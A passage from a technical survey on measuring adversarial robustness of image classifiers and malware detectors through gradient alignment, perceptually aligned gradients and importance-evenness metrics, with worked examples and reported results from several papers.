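The alignment therefore equals the L2 robustness radius. Let $x = (3,4)$ be an image with two pixels, ignoring the usual limits on pixel values, and let $w = (4,3)$. The score is 24 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the radius and alignment are both 4.8. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to 0 is $(-3.84, -2.88)$, which takes the image to $(-0.84, 1.12)$. If the weights were $(3,4)$, the same as the image, the radius and alignment would both be 5, the maximum for an image of length 5.

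Adding a bias of −20 to the first classifier lowers the score to 4 and the radius to $4/5 = 0.8$, but leaves the gradient at $(4,3)$ and the alignment at 4.8. A bias of +20 would instead raise the radius to 8.8, again with an alignment of 4.8. In general, the radius and the alignment can differ by up to $|b|/\|w\|_2$, which is 4 here.

The equality also depends on the L2 norm, because the L-infinity radius has the L1 norm of $w$ in the denominator. Without the bias, the weights $(4,3)$ give an L-infinity radius of $24/7 \approx 3.43$. The weights $(0,1)$, which use only the second pixel, give a radius of 4 in either norm. Alignment is higher for the first classifier (4.8) than for the second (4), although fooling the second takes a larger L-infinity perturbation.

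### Binarized alignment

With more than one logit, alignment can be much larger than the true radius, even in a linear model without biases. Suppose that two classes have weights $(3,4)$ and $(7,0)$. For the image $(3,4)$, the logits are 25 and 21, so the model predicts the first class. The gradient of the first logit equals the image, so the alignment is 5, the maximum for this image. But the margin is 4 and the difference between the weights, $(-4,4)$, has length 5.66, so the true radius is only $4/5.66 \approx 0.71$.

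The decision depends on the difference between two logits, and alignment uses the gradient of only one. Etmann and colleagues therefore define a second version. Let $j^*$ be the rival class that gives the smallest ratio in the formula for linearized robustness (margin divided by the norm of the gradient difference), and let $g^\dagger = \nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_{j^*}(x)$. The binarized alignment is

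$$\alpha^\dagger(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g^\dagger\rangle|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}.$$

In the example, binarized alignment is 0.71, the same as the radius. Unlike plain alignment, it does not change if someone adds the same function to every logit. However, the gradients needed to find $j^*$ are also enough to calculate the linearized robustness, so binarized alignment is of little use as a score. It is useful for explaining when plain alignment should work.

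### Networks with and without biases

Most ReLU networks without biases have the property that brightening the image by a positive factor $a$ multiplies every logit by $a$, so that $z_i(ax) = a\,z_i(x)$. Mathematicians call such a function positively one-homogeneous. Convolutions, pooling and skip connections all scale with their input in this way, and so does the ReLU itself, because $\max(0, at) = a\max(0,t)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives

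$$\langle x, \nabla z_i(x)\rangle = z_i(x).$$

The inner product of the image and a logit's gradient is thus the logit. Subtracting the equation for class $j^*$ from that for class $c$ shows that $\langle x, g^\dagger\rangle$ is the margin. Binarized alignment and linearized robustness then have the same numerator and denominator, so they are equal at every image. In these networks, binarized alignment therefore includes the margin, which a score based only on the gradient's norm leaves out.

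Real networks do have biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) handles them by treating each bias as an additional input. If someone multiplies the pixels and the biases by $a$ together, the logits again grow by the factor $a$, and the same argument gives

$$z_i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x z_i(x)\rangle + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial z_i(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

Etmann and colleagues prove the same formula in a different way and call it the homogeneous decomposition. For example, a single neuron with one pixel, $z = 2\max(0, 3x-1)$, outputs 4 at $x = 1$. The derivative with respect to the pixel is 6, which multiplied by the pixel value of 1 contributes 6. The derivative with respect to the bias is 2, which multiplied by the bias of −1 contributes −2. The two contributions add up to the output of 4.

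The sum over the biases, written $\beta_i$, stays constant while the image moves within a region where no ReLU switches on or off. Batch normalization, a step in many convolutional networks that subtracts stored averages from the activations, also contributes to $\beta_i$, so a network can have a large bias term even if its convolutions have no biases. The decomposition is exact for ReLU networks. For smooth activations such as GeLU, *Full-Gradient Representation* adds implicit biases that account for the curve of the activation function.

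### The two error terms

With $\beta^\dagger = \beta_c - \beta_{j^*}$, and with a bar over a vector to show that it has been scaled to length 1, the decomposition leads to a bound on linearized robustness:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2\,\big\|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\big\|_2 + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2},$$

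where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The term with $\beta^\dagger$ is the share of the biases, and it corresponds to $|b|/\|w\|_2$ in the linear classifier. The term with $\|x\|_2$ is the price of using one logit's gradient in place of a difference. It is small if the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

The bound sets only an upper limit on linearized robustness. A model with large linearized robustness and small error terms must therefore have large alignment, but large alignment does not guarantee robustness. In the example with weights $(3,4)$ and $(7,0)$, the bias term is 0 and the direction term is 6.55, so the bound allows a radius of up to 11.55, sixteen times the true 0.71. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the right-hand side may be much larger than the left, and they present the inequalities mainly to explain how alignment and robustness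 can diverge. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) nevertheless used the bound as the starting point for a training method.

A third inequality removes the bias term by shifting the image. Define $\xi = x + \beta^\dagger g^\dagger/\|g^\dagger\|_2^2$, which shifts $x$ along $g^\dagger$ by the distance that the biases account for. In the linear classifier with a bias of −20, $\xi$ is $(-0.2, 1.6)$, and the alignment there is 0.8, the correct radius. The same shift works for every image in a linear classifier with a bias, but in a network the shift varies from image to image and the gradient at $\xi$ may point in a different direction from $g^\dagger$. The inequality therefore includes a new error term that measures this difference in direction.

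### Median alignment and median robustness

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on two series of networks. They made each series progressively more robust with double backpropagation, which here adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient. For MNIST they trained 16 small convolutional networks with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000. For ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with $\lambda$ from $10^4$ to $10^7$, in steps of half a power of ten.

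For every model, Etmann and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from validation images with each of three attacks and recorded the L2 length of the perturbations. The simplest attack searches along the direction of the loss gradient for the nearest point where the class changes. The second is PGD for the L2 norm. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, uses optimization to look for the closest adversarial example. As expected, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack consistently found smaller perturbations than the line search. Etmann and colleagues compared medians instead of averages because some perturbations, especially those from the line search, were extremely long.

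On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness for every attack used to measure robustness, and it seemed to rise more than proportionally. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off, so the most robust networks had nearly the same alignment as somewhat weaker ones. A score that levels off can still separate fragile models from robust ones, but it can't be used to rank the robust ones. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a different measure of gradient quality, which peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined.

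The networks in each series share an architecture, dataset and training method, and differ only in the strength of the penalty. This is a favourable test for any score. Etmann and colleagues say that further experiments should determine how much the results depend on the training method, and suggest trying other norms. The penalty also shrinks the gradient directly, so a rise in both alignment and robustness does not show that alignment contributed to robustness.

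### Individual images

The two datasets differ greatly in a way that the medians don't show. Etmann and colleagues also plotted alignment against linearized robustness image by image, within a single model. The two were highly correlated on MNIST, but had no visible correlation on ImageNet for any model in the series. The linearization doesn't explain this difference, since linearized robustness matched the attack results closely on both datasets.

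Etmann and colleagues explain statistically how the median alignment can rise with robustness even though the two are unrelated on single photographs. Without the absolute value, the product of the image and the normalized gradient is positive for some images and negative for others, and on ImageNet its median was about zero. The median alignment, which is computed from the absolute values, therefore measures how widely these products scatter around zero. The scatter grew as the models became more robust, although an image with a large product was no harder to attack than one with a small product.

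A negative product means that multiplying all pixel values by a number just above 1, which slightly brightens the image, lowers the logit of the predicted class. The product was negative for roughly half the ImageNet images. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a gradient that resembles the photographic negative of the image scores the same as one that resembles the image. So median alignment may help to compare two ImageNet models, but it doesn't show which photographs an attacker could most easily alter.

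### Why alignment levelled off on MNIST

To explain the different curves, Etmann and colleagues measured how much each term contributed to its bound. On ImageNet, binarized alignment's share of the shorter bound, $\alpha^\dagger + |\beta^\dagger|/\|g^\dagger\|_2$, grew from below 0.55 in the least robust model to almost 0.85 in the most robust. Plain alignment's share of the longer bound grew about sevenfold. On MNIST, binarized alignment made up nearly all of the shorter bound at low robustness, and its share dropped sharply as robustness increased.

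Etmann and colleagues also divided the median of $|\langle x, g^\dagger\rangle|$ by the median margin. In a network without biases, this ratio would be 1. On ImageNet it rose from about 0.4 to almost 1. (A sentence in their paper gives these figures for MNIST, but the paper's plot and their conference slides give them for ImageNet.) On MNIST the ratio stayed close to 1 until the median linearized robustness reached about 2.4, then fell quickly below 0.5. Alignment levelled off at around the same point.

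They suggest that the gradient penalty had opposite effects on the two kinds of network. A network that classifies ImageNet accurately has to be very nonlinear, and they conjecture that the penalty pushed it towards the linear case, where alignment and robustness coincide. Both the robustness and the strength of the connection then increased, which would account for the steep rise. The small MNIST networks started out close to the ideal case. As the penalty grew, these networks relied more on their biases, and the weaker connection roughly cancelled the gain in robustness.

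The timing on MNIST supports this account. The account is less secure for ImageNet, because two medians can agree when the individual values do not. Suppose that three images have margins of 1, 2 and 3, and products $\langle x, g^\dagger\rangle$ of 3, −2 and 1. The median margin and the median absolute product are both 2, so their ratio is 1, but the biases contribute −2, 4 and 2 to the margins. Something like this must have happened in the robust ImageNet models. If the biases had contributed little on each image, binarized alignment would have matched linearized robustness image by image. But Etmann and colleagues report that their observations on plain alignment, including the missing correlation, also hold for the binarized version.

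Alignment is hard to use for scoring unfamiliar models because the strength of its connection to robustness depends on how much of the margin comes from the biases. Two networks with equal robustness can have different alignments for this reason alone.

### Colour space, shifts and normalization

Alignment depends on how the image is encoded, as Etmann and colleagues point out. The most serious case is a shift of all pixel values. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. They gave it the same weights but adjusted the biases of its first layer to compensate for the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs and gradients for every digit, but the maps that multiply the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, were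 different. The numerator of alignment is the absolute value of the sum over all pixels of such a map.

In the two-pixel example without a bias, subtracting 3.5 from both pixels changes the image to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and adding a bias of 24.5 compensates for the shift. The classifier behaves as before, with a score of 24 and a radius of 4.8, but the alignment falls from 4.8 to 0.1. Anyone who can choose the encoding can therefore change the alignment at will.

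Rescaling does less harm, because dividing all pixel values by the same number shrinks the alignment and the L2 radius by the same factor, so models can still be compared as long as they all use the same scale. The medians that Etmann and colleagues plot for ImageNet run into the hundreds, while those for MNIST lie between about 1 and 5, presumably in large part because the ImageNet pixel values ranged from 0 to 255. A conversion between colour spaces that only mixes the three colour values linearly leaves the inner product of image and gradient unchanged, but it generally changes the gradient's length and the L2 distance between images. For a linear classifier without a bias, alignment still equals the radius in the new coordinates, but the order of two models can change because the norm now measures distance differently. Common preprocessing for ImageNet subtracts an average from each colour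 channel and then divides each channel by a different number, so it combines a shift with a change of norm.

The zero point also affects how well alignment agrees with what people see. Consider a row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which has an edge in the middle. A gradient of $(0,-1,1,0)$ marks the edge exactly and has an alignment of 0.42. The uniform gradient $(1,1,1,1)$ does not mark the edge, yet its alignment is 1. After subtracting the row's mean of 0.5 from every pixel, the edge gradient still has an alignment of 0.42, but the uniform one has 0. Centring the values brings alignment closer to a correlation. If the image and gradient both have mean zero and the image has length 1, alignment equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation coefficient.

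MNIST digits are an extreme case, because most of their pixels are black and have the value 0. The gradient at these pixels adds nothing to the inner product but increases the norm in the denominator. If a network recognizes a digit partly by the absence of a stroke, its gradient may rightly be large there, which lowers the alignment. For this reason, Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. To compare several models, one should at least take all gradients with respect to the same raw pixels and treat each model's normalization as part of the network. The subtracted averages then become part of the network's biases, and black is still the zero point, but only by convention.

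## Whether gradients that resemble the image make a model robust

Anyone who ranks models by alignment assumes that a model with image-like gradients is robust. The early observations support only the converse, that robust models have such gradients. If fragile models often had them too, a high alignment score would be weak evidence of robustness. Researchers have since tested the assumption by training networks to have image-like gradients and then attacking them.

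### Perceptually aligned gradients

Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that look to people like the objects in the image. Researchers check for them in two ways. Tsipras and colleagues plotted one gradient per image and looked for recognizable features. Others start from a photograph, take many gradient steps that raise the logit of a chosen class, and see whether the result looks like that class. These steps may turn a cat into something like a dog if the network was adversarially trained, but an ordinary network only makes the photograph grainy.

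The alignment score compares the gradient with the image itself, so it corresponds loosely to the first check but not to the second, because a gradient that turns a cat into a dog should not look like the cat. Researchers usually judge both checks by eye and get a yes or no, which is a poor basis for ranking.

### Randomized smoothing

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether the effect is peculiar to adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's output at an image with its average output over many noisy copies of that image:

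$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right].$$

Averaging makes the output change slowly, and one can certify that the prediction stays constant within a certain L2 distance of the image.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and used PGD to push photographs towards other classes. At each step they averaged the logit gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. They allowed changes up to an L2 distance of 40, or roughly 0.1 per colour value, which is far more than an ordinary attack allows. The resulting images resembled the chosen classes, although a generated solar dish was several overlapping dishes. PGD tended to produce a single object when they used more noise and scattered features over the picture when they used less.

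Recognizable gradients therefore occur without adversarial training. But averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, is known to clean up explanation maps. The ordinary network in the comparison had neither the averaging nor the training on noisy images, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging alone. The evidence also consists entirely of pictures.

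### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. Suppose they form a smooth surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Any small perturbation of an image $x$ then splits into a part along the surface, which leads to other realistic images, and a part perpendicular to it, which leads to unrealistic ones. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions along the surface at $x$, and $P^\perp$ the projection onto the perpendicular directions.

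Take one output $f$ of the model and add random noise $u$ with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. To first order the output changes by $\langle\nabla f(x), u\rangle$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, the average is $\sigma^2\|P^\perp\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \;\to\; \frac{\|P^\perp\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2} \quad\text{as } \sigma\to 0.$$

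The left side measures how much of the model's response to noise comes from off-manifold directions. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If the gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and one of length 4 off it, both sides are 16/25. A model that is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise must therefore have gradients that point along the manifold, and vice versa.

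The result concerns only a ratio, which would stay the same if the model responded ten times as strongly to every small perturbation. A model's gradient can therefore lie exactly on the manifold while the model is fragile to small perturbations along it.

A gradient along the manifold need not look like the object, since changing the background also leads to realistic images. The paper therefore considers the Bayes optimal classifier, which assigns every image the true probability of each class. (The data distribution must be blurred with a little noise for these probabilities to exist off the manifold.) The gradient of this classifier combines the gradients of the class distributions, so it lies along the manifold. If the background is independent of the label, its contributions cancel, which leaves only the discriminative parts of the image, called the signal. The paper proves this and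 conjectures that people recognize a gradient exactly when it is confined to the signal.

The remaining step is to explain why ordinary robust training should lead to such gradients, although it penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so a gradient penalty splits into

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|_2^2 = \lambda\|P\nabla f\|_2^2 + \lambda\|P^\perp\nabla f\|_2^2.$$

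Images of different classes all lie on the manifold, so the output has to change along it. Reducing the on-manifold term therefore conflicts with accuracy, while reducing the off-manifold term doesn't lower accuracy on the training images, so training should remove the off-manifold term first. This argument is informal, and the paper states that it has no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

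### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

The paper tested the prediction by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and other methods at increasing strengths. It estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much the classifiers' outputs changed under noise along the manifold and noise off it. With little or no regularization, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold. Stronger regularization reduced that sensitivity, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy on clean images dropped steeply with it.

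The paper distinguishes three regimes. Weakly robust models are accurate but sensitive to changes off the manifold. "Bayes-aligned" models are accurate and relatively insensitive to those changes. Excessively robust models are also insensitive to changes that matter for the class. To measure how recognizable the gradients were, the paper compared them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which changes make a noisy picture more realistic. It used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgements. The similarity rose through the first regime, peaked in the second and declined in the third.

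This makes the score ambiguous, because models on either side of the peak can have the same value. Clean accuracy helps to tell them apart. Which should rank higher depends on how robustness is measured. The excessively robust model may have larger robustness radii, but its robust accuracy cannot exceed its low clean accuracy. Among the pretrained ImageNet models in the paper, similarity was still rising with robustness, so the peak may not matter for the models that people want to compare.

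### Training on the maps of a robust model

A clean test of whether image-like gradients cause robustness would change the direction of the gradients while keeping their size and the margins fixed. It would also use nothing derived from an already robust model, and it would measure robustness with a strong attack. The experiments so far only partly meet these conditions.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to minimize

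$$L(x,y) - \lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla z_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m\|\nabla z_y(x)\|_2,$$

where $I(x)$ is a target map for the image. The second term turns the gradient of the correct class's logit towards the target, and the third shrinks it. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with all values close to the map's mean set to zero. The method therefore changes direction and size together and needs a robust model to begin with. Noack and colleagues say that they do not intend it as a practical defence.

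The most useful evidence comes from a control in which the pixels of every target map were scrambled. The objective and the values in the maps stayed the same, but the maps no longer resembled anything. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on intact maps had a robust accuracy of 14.25% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 1.87% for one trained on scrambled maps. Their clean accuracies were nearly equal, at 85.69% and 85.70%. Penalizing the gradients of all the logits without a target gave a robust accuracy of 2.51%, and the adversarially trained network that supplied the maps reached 25.37%.

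On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels and recorded the gradient's norm. Robust accuracy and the norm both fell as they scrambled more pixels, so a larger gradient can't explain the loss of robustness. The margins may have shrunk too, but the paper does not report them.

The attack was PGD with 40 steps and three random restarts. Noack and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the restarts instead of counting an image as fooled when any restart succeeded, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. They ran no gradient-free attack, so they could not rule out gradient masking, a real concern for a method that manipulates gradients. The student may also have learned more from the maps than to make its gradients resemble the image, since the maps contain information about which pixels a robust network relies on. Noack and colleagues counter that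 SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than the same network's plain gradients, and that on MNIST the student sometimes withstood L-infinity attacks better than its teacher. But the teacher had trained only on L2 perturbations, which left it less prepared for L-infinity attacks.

### Training on class images and diffusion models

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed both the robust teacher and the size penalty. Their loss is

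$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\cos\big(\nabla z_k(x),\, g_k(x)\big)\right).$$

It gives every class its own target $g_k(x)$, a direction in which changing the image should make it look more like class $k$. Each of the three simplest targets is a representative of the class minus the current image. The representative is an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all the class's training images, or the nearest image in a limited set of them. The fourth target is the difference between two directions that a diffusion model estimates, one towards realistic images in general and one towards realistic images of the class.

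Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with AutoAttack, using an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ResNet clean | ResNet L2 | ResNet L-inf. | Transformer clean | Transformer L2 | Transformer L-inf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
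| One image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

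On the ResNet, even the class average, a blurry picture that takes seconds to compute, raised L2 robust accuracy from zero to 47%. This is strong evidence that the direction of the gradient matters, because AutoAttack rarely overestimates robustness and the classifier never trained on a perturbed image. Unlike the class averages, the diffusion targets are not fully independent of perturbations, because a diffusion model learns by removing noise from images and so has information about the inputs near them.

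The method also beat adversarial training on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, with robust accuracy of 43.53% compared with 28.30% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The comparisons on STL and on the transformer favor the new method, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and works poorly on transformers trained from scratch. Its clean accuracy was low in both cases. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the diffusion targets gave robust accuracy of 25.21% for L2 and only 5.50% for L-infinity.

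Ganz and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. Larger values made the modified images look more like the chosen classes and made the networks more robust. This result comes closest to supporting a ranking, but it comes from a single training method, and the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

### How a change of direction shrinks the gradient

The cosine in the loss does not depend on the gradient's norm, and Ganz and colleagues say their method acts on the gradient's direction regardless of its size. But they did not hold the norm fixed or report it, and there is good reason to expect it to fall.

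Their experiment with two-dimensional data illustrates this. All 6,000 points lie near six centres on a straight line, with the two classes alternating along it. Neighbouring centres are about 45 apart, so a classifier with boundaries halfway between them could withstand most L2 perturbations of length 15. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its boundary ran close to the line, and PGD with perturbations up to that length reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training with nearest-neighbour targets, which point along the line, raised accuracy under the same attack to 75.5%.

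The line represents the data manifold. The output has to change along the line to tell the classes apart, so the gradient's component along the line has a minimum size. The training data don't limit the perpendicular component. Suppose the component along the line has length 1 and the perpendicular component has length 10, which gives the whole gradient a length of 10.05. If training reduces the perpendicular component to 0.5, the gradient turns towards the line and its length falls to 1.12. If the margin stays the same, linearized robustness becomes about nine times as large.

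Something similar holds for the alignment score in a ReLU network without biases. There the inner product of the image and a logit's gradient equals the logit, so that

$$\|\nabla z_c(x)\|_2 = \frac{|z_c(x)|}{\alpha(x)}.$$

Doubling the alignment without changing the logit halves the gradient's norm. It may therefore be impossible to change only the gradient's direction, and a robust result can't be attributed to direction rather than size. An alignment score may be useful largely because, for logits of a given size, it indicates how small the gradient is.

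### Gradients that follow edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a simpler target on full ImageNet: the image's edge map, which they computed by squaring and adding the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. They trained Swin-B so that the gradient of a class's logit pointed in the same direction as this map. At each step they picked one class at random, favouring the likely ones. The objective did not penalise the gradient's norm but, as in the work of Ganz and colleagues, nothing held the norm fixed.

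The resulting network kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, about 62% of what adversarial training achieved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Aligning either the loss gradient or the absolute values of the logit gradient with the edges did not give good results, so the effect depends on details largely unrelated to how the map looks.

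They also measured, for 10,000 validation images, how strongly the magnitude of the gradient correlated with the edges, using the logarithm of both.

| Training of Swin-B | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correlation with edges, logit gradient | Correlation with edges, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 35% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 52% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
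| Adversarial training | 56% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The correlation for the logit gradient is highest in the edge-aligned network, presumably because training had optimized something very close to this correlation, but that network is the least robust of the last three. The correlation for the loss gradient ranks that network correctly. Neither correlation separates the gradient penalty from adversarial training. Even for the loss gradient, the two averages differ by only about 0.001, while the correlation typically varies by 0.16 from image to image. Both correlations do distinguish ordinary training from the other three methods.

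### Recognizable gradients without much robustness

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, provide the clearest evidence against inferring robustness from how a gradient looks. They adversarially trained four wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. All four had gradients that visibly resembled the image, and large perturbations made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. Under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the networks' accuracies were 4.53%, 14.41%, 27.30% and 47.37%, in order of increasing training budget. The attack was fairly weak, so these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the first network is certainly fragile at that budget.

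The network trained with the smallest budget kept 34.33% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, while an ordinary network kept 0.01%. Its recognizable gradients therefore did reflect some robustness, but they didn't indicate how much more robustness larger training budgets would bring. In a more extreme case, the transformers that Ganz and colleagues trained with the three simple targets had gradients that looked better aligned than those of the ordinary transformer, yet their L-infinity robust accuracy was about 0.2%.

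A judge who only decides whether gradients look like the image can separate the ordinary network from the other four, which ranks four of the ten possible pairs. The other six pairs are ties, although robust accuracy varies by a factor of ten among those four networks. A numerical score could do better, as median alignment did on ImageNet.

Some measures of map quality may even fall as robustness rises. Aggarwal and colleagues also used explanation maps to locate birds in photographs, counting a box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. An ordinary ResNet-50 located 60.37% of the birds, while networks adversarially trained with three increasing budgets located 77.93%, 74.55% and 69.93%. The paper did not report the robust accuracy of these networks, but if it rose with the training budget, as it did on CIFAR-10, this measure would rank the three adversarially trained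 networks in reverse order of robustness.

### Robust models and human categories

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust models have recognizable gradients because their features are closer to human perception. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models also classify as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

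Each classifier's choices matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made with that classifier, which is chance level. The majority of the other participants predicted a person's answer correctly 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design makes the classifiers' average about 50%, because a person's answer always agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the informative result is that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

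Another test avoids this limitation by using 17 RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues selected the pictures so that robust classifiers would disagree on them.

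The study compares labels, not gradients or explanation maps, so it can't show whether an alignment score tracks robustness. But it weakens the idea that robustness and resemblance to human vision are a single property, so that measuring one would also measure the other. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used gradient ascent from random noise to collect inputs that networks classify with high confidence. Even in the most robust networks, they found signs of agreement with human perception for only a few classes.

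## Scores based on how evenly importance is spread

Spread scores measure how evenly a map divides importance among the input's features, regardless of the total amount. The idea comes from computer security. A spammer can evade a filter that relies on three words by misspelling those three, but must rewrite much more of the message if the filter uses a little evidence from each of two hundred words.

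*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a direct measure of an attacker's effort, called the hardness of evasion. This is the smallest number of features an attacker must change in a malicious sample to evade the classifier, averaged over many samples. It resembles a robustness radius, but it counts changes instead of measuring their size. The paper also describes weight evenness, which measures how evenly a classifier's weights are distributed, so it requires no attack but applies only to linear classifiers.

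*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested the principle on Android malware by capping every weight of a linear detector. To reduce the detection rate to 60%, an attacker who knew everything about the detector had to change only two features without the cap, but fifteen with it. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) moved from weights to explanation maps, which can also be computed for nonlinear detectors.

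### The two evenness metrics

Let $r$ be a map with $m$ values, and sort them by absolute size so that $|r_{(1)}|$ is the largest. The share of the total importance that belongs to the top $k$ features is

$$F(r,k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|r_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}|r_{(j)}|}.$$

The first metric adds up these shares for every $k$ and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{E}_1(r) = \frac{2}{m-1}\left[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\right].$$

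It is 0 if one feature has all the importance and 1 if all features have the same amount. The second metric compares the average importance with the largest:

$$\mathcal{E}_2(r) = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\|r\|_1}{\|r\|_\infty}.$$

$\mathcal{E}_2$ ranges from $1/m$ to 1. For the map $(3, 3, -2, 2)$, the top-$k$ shares are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 2.7, so $\mathcal{E}_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}(4-2.7) \approx 0.87$ and $\mathcal{E}_2 = 10/(4\cdot 3) \approx 0.83$. The map $(7, 1, -1, 1)$ has the same total absolute importance, but its shares add up to 3.4, so $\mathcal{E}_1 = 0.40$ and $\mathcal{E}_2 = 10/28 \approx 0.36$.

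The metrics can disagree, because $\mathcal{E}_2$ depends only on the total and the largest value. For example, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is higher for the map $(4,2,2,2)$ than for $(3,3,3,0)$ (0.80 versus 0.67), but $\mathcal{E}_2$ is lower (0.63 versus 0.75). Multiplying the whole map by a constant changes neither metric, so neither measures the size of the gradient.

### The adversarial robustness metric

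Melis and colleagues compared evenness with a measure based on attacks. For each of several budgets $\varepsilon$, they attacked $n$ malicious apps and recorded the detector's loss $\ell_i$ on each manipulated app. Their adversarial robustness metric is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\ell_i}\right].$$

When the loss is cross-entropy, $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the probability that the detector still gives to the correct class. If an app has losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3 at three budgets, the terms are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, and $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.50. The metric is smoother than robust accuracy because it falls as the detector becomes less confident in the correct class, even before the prediction changes.

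### Correlations on Android malware

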